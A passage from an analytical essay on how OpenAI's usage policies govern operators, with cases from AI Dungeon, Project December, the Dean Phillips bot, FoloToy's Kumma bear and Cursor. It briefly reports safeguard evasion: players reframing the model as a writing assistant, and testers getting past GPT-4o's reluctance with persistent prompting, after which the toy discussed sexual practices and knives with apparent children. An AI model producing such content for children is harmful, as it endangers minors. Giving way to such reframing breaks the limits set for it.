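In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its service-specific rules with one set of policies for all its products. The current version does not mention romantic companions. The user's age now matters more than the bot's purpose. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* explains that OpenAI guides the model to take extra care with romantic or sexualized role-play when talking to people who said at sign-up that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that in August 2026 the company added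 further guidance to the Model Spec on how a model should relate to teenagers.

This is a better rule in principle. A flirtatious bot poses very different risks to a 70-year-old widower and a 13-year-old girl, and the 2024 ban treated them alike. But the rule depends on knowing a user's age, and anyone can type a false date of birth.

### AI Dungeon and Project December under the current rules

AI Dungeon's current rules, which allow explicit fiction for adults and forbid sexual content involving minors, fit OpenAI's current policies fairly well. The main difficulty is with teenage players, because OpenAI forbids "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". Read broadly, this could bar a 15-year-old from any fantasy combat. OpenAI probably means graphic violence, since it uses the word "graphic" elsewhere in the same list, but a cautious operator would keep teenagers on a mild setting or exclude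 them.

A game also makes it harder for a model to infer a user's age. If a customer tells a bank's chatbot that she is 14, she probably is. If a player types "I am 14 and I hide behind the barrels", this may describe the player, the character or both. Treating every such line as a statement about the player would spoil many coming-of-age stories, but never doing so would miss some children.

The chain of command also explains why Latitude's advice to players about refusals sometimes works. Telling the model that it is a writing assistant changes the context, which can override a guideline but should not override a hard rule, however the player words the prompt.

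Project December would have an easier time under OpenAI's current usage policies than it did in 2021. OpenAI told Jason Rohrer then to stop users from designing bots, add a filter and monitor for toxic language, and he refused. The current policies contain no general requirement to do any of these things. OpenAI offers operators moderation tools and does its own monitoring. Rohrer would presumably still object to the monitoring, since OpenAI's software would be checking conversations he regarded as private.

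The simulation of Jessica Pereira would probably be allowed too. OpenAI forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Pereira could not consent, but Joshua Barbeau knew he was talking to a bot. Rohrer's joke on his wife, in which a bot texted her as Ryan Gosling, would be much harder to defend because it was meant to confuse her.

A different rule could apply to Project December. Since November 2026 OpenAI has required its prior approval for any "model-access intermediary", meaning a service that lets third parties use its models directly. An application does not count as one just because it runs on an OpenAI model. Project December falls somewhere between the two, because it was an application whose users chose the model and wrote nearly all of the prompt. The rule brings back review before launch for a narrow class of services that are among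 the most open-ended. OpenAI has not defined "directly", so an operator like Rohrer would have to ask whether his service needs approval.

OpenAI also now says it can permit an otherwise forbidden use for a particular partner after considering the partner, its commitments, the proposed use and the safeguards. In 2021 it exempted Latitude from its content filter without publishing any such criteria.

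### A candidate, a teddy bear and a code editor

In January 2024, visitors to the website Dean.Bot could talk aloud with an imitation of Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination. A political action committee supporting Phillips had hired the startup Delphi to build the bot on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account four days before the New Hampshire primary. An OpenAI spokesperson said the developer had been "knowingly violating" rules against political campaigning and against impersonating someone without consent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Congressman Dean Phillips*.

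NY1's *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) reports that Delphi denied knowingly breaking OpenAI's terms, saying it had mistakenly believed they allowed the bot, and that the bot carried a disclaimer identifying it as AI. The disclaimer weakens the charge of deception but not the charge of campaigning, and the rule against campaigning was hardly obscure. Still, the old production review would have prevented Delphi's mistake, because OpenAI would have refused within days an applicant who described a voice bot that imitated a candidate and was paid for by his supporters. Instead, OpenAI acted in response to a Washington Post story about the committee, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*.

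The second case was Kumma, a talking teddy bear for children from the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on GPT-4o by default. In November 2025 researchers at the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organization, reported that Kumma had explained sexual practices at length to testers standing in for a child and asked which they would like to explore. AFP reports that the researchers had introduced the subject themselves and that some conversations lasted up to an hour. That is a reasonable way to test a toy, since children also raise unsuitable subjects and can talk to a toy for that long.

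OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. It told the press that its rules against endangering or sexualizing minors applied to every developer on its API, and that "we monitor and enforce them", as quoted in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and began what it called a company-wide safety audit, which took a week.

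By the end of the month the bear was back on sale, and customers on FoloToy's website could choose to run it on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had just released. Landymore concludes in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that OpenAI had apparently lifted the suspension. Neither company answered his question about it. But AFP reported, citing FoloToy's website, that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

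Both reports could be accurate. Coze has let developers choose among models from several companies, so FoloToy may have reached GPT-5.1 through Coze while its own OpenAI account stayed closed, though there is no direct evidence of this. If so, OpenAI's later approval rule for intermediaries could help prevent such access. Otherwise, OpenAI restored FoloToy's access in about two weeks without explaining why.

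On 28 August 2026, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end its contract for Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, on 12 November. The decision had little to do with what users were doing. SpaceX had announced in June that it would buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares, and Shah and Kalia report that it completed the purchase in August. By then SpaceX included xAI, one of OpenAI's competitors.

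In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI says it is ending its contract with Cursor because it cannot be confident that SpaceX will keep to its terms, given that Elon Musk's companies have broken contracts before. According to OpenAI, Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI does not accuse Cursor of any wrongdoing, and it praises Cursor's team. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI chose the latest end date the contract allowed but would not supply new models in the meantime. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

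| | Delphi, 2024 | FoloToy, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | The Washington Post, according to IBTimes UK | PIRG | OpenAI, after a public takeover |
| Stated ground | Campaigning, and impersonation without consent | Endangering or sexualizing minors | Doubt that the new owner would keep to the terms |
| Notice | None reported | None reported | 76 days |
| Access restored | Not stated | Apparently, within weeks | OpenAI proposed 12 November 2026 as the end date |

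Much of the difference in notice is easy to justify. Nobody should have had to wait 76 days for the bear to stop, and long notice to a campaign bot a few days before a vote would have let it finish its work. Cursor's users, however, were professionals in the middle of projects, and OpenAI had found no fault with the product.

Contracts also explain part of it. OpenAI says it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners, and Cursor's contract set the notice period. A lone developer like Rohrer has no such contract. He announced Samantha's shutdown only a day ahead, and people may miss a companion more than a code editor. Without much burden to itself, OpenAI could promise every operator a minimum notice period, with an exception for urgent danger.

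The Cursor decision also creates a new risk for operators, since one can follow every rule and still lose access to its model because of who buys the company. OpenAI's reasons have some merit. A record of broken contracts is decent evidence about future ones, and OpenAI had said publicly that its next model, Astra, needed closer control. But it also had a commercial reason to keep its models from a competitor's subsidiary, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted.

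### What a model's refusals can and cannot replace

Refusals would have spared AI Dungeon much of its trouble in 2021, because a scene that the model refuses to write never enters the story. Refusals also protect users when an operator has no moderators.

A model's own reluctance can replace a filter only as far as it is reliable. GPT-4o was newer and far more carefully trained than GPT-3, yet PIRG's testers got past its reluctance with what Landymore calls "persistent but simple prompting". When they tested the bear, Kumma, with another company's model, Mistral, it explained where to find knives and how to light matches. So an operator can also change how careful its product is just by changing the model.

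A deeper limitation is that an operator decides what text the model receives. According to OpenAI (2025), the model should obey operators and users except in certain categories that require it to refuse or give a safer answer. That is sensible, since a shop's service bot would be useless if it required proof of every instruction. But an operator can write that all its users are adults without ever asking them, or describe campaign material as voter education. OpenAI is aware of this, since the October 2026 Spec lists harmful instructions from developers among its main sources of risk. A model can detect an openly harmful instruction much more easily than one that is merely untrue.

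Some of the best evidence never reaches the provider. Anyone in the room with Kumma can hear when a four-year-old is talking to it. If the toy converts speech to text before sending it, the model receives only a written question about matches, and the spelling may not reveal the child's age. The provider also doesn't see the age range printed on the box, the advertisement, or what the operator's software adds to a reply or cuts from it. It also doesn't see conversations that the operator sends to another company's model.

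Operators could supply some of this information by telling the provider whom each product is for and how they check ages. OpenAI asked a version of that question in its production review and dropped it in 2022. Operators could still lie, but a statement on file would make the lie easy to prove later. It would also give honest operators a chance to notice that they were selling a toy bear with a chatbot meant for adults.

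### How consistently OpenAI enforces its rules

The FoloToy case is the most informative recent example, and it reflects poorly on OpenAI's monitoring. The bear was an ordinary commercial product, and the conversations PIRG objected to ran on OpenAI's model. OpenAI may have flagged some of them internally, but it announced the suspension only after PIRG published its findings. The Delphi suspension also followed outside attention. In 2021, by contrast, OpenAI said its own system had found the stories on AI Dungeon.

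Two cases are weak evidence of the overall rate, and they probably make OpenAI look worse than it is. Reporters write about violations that they or campaigners discover, and usually not about cases where OpenAI's software closes an unknown developer's account. The two cases could also make OpenAI look better than it is, because products that break the rules without attracting a journalist or a consumer group don't appear in the news either.

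A fairer test would start from the products. Researchers could buy 50 AI toys at random, identify those that break the rules of the company whose model they use, and tell no one for three months. They would then count how many of these toys the providers had acted against without being told. Staying silent about a toy as bad as Kumma would be hard to justify, so the researchers would have to limit the test to milder violations, such as a toy that claims to be a qualified doctor.

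Consistency also depends on what happens after a suspension. FoloToy said its week of work had strengthened its content moderation and child-safety safeguards, while Landymore thought the change was largely a switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. OpenAI did not say publicly what FoloToy had to fix before it could return, or whether OpenAI had retested the bear. Another toymaker trying to avoid the same mistake would have learned little from the episode beyond the need to use a newer model.
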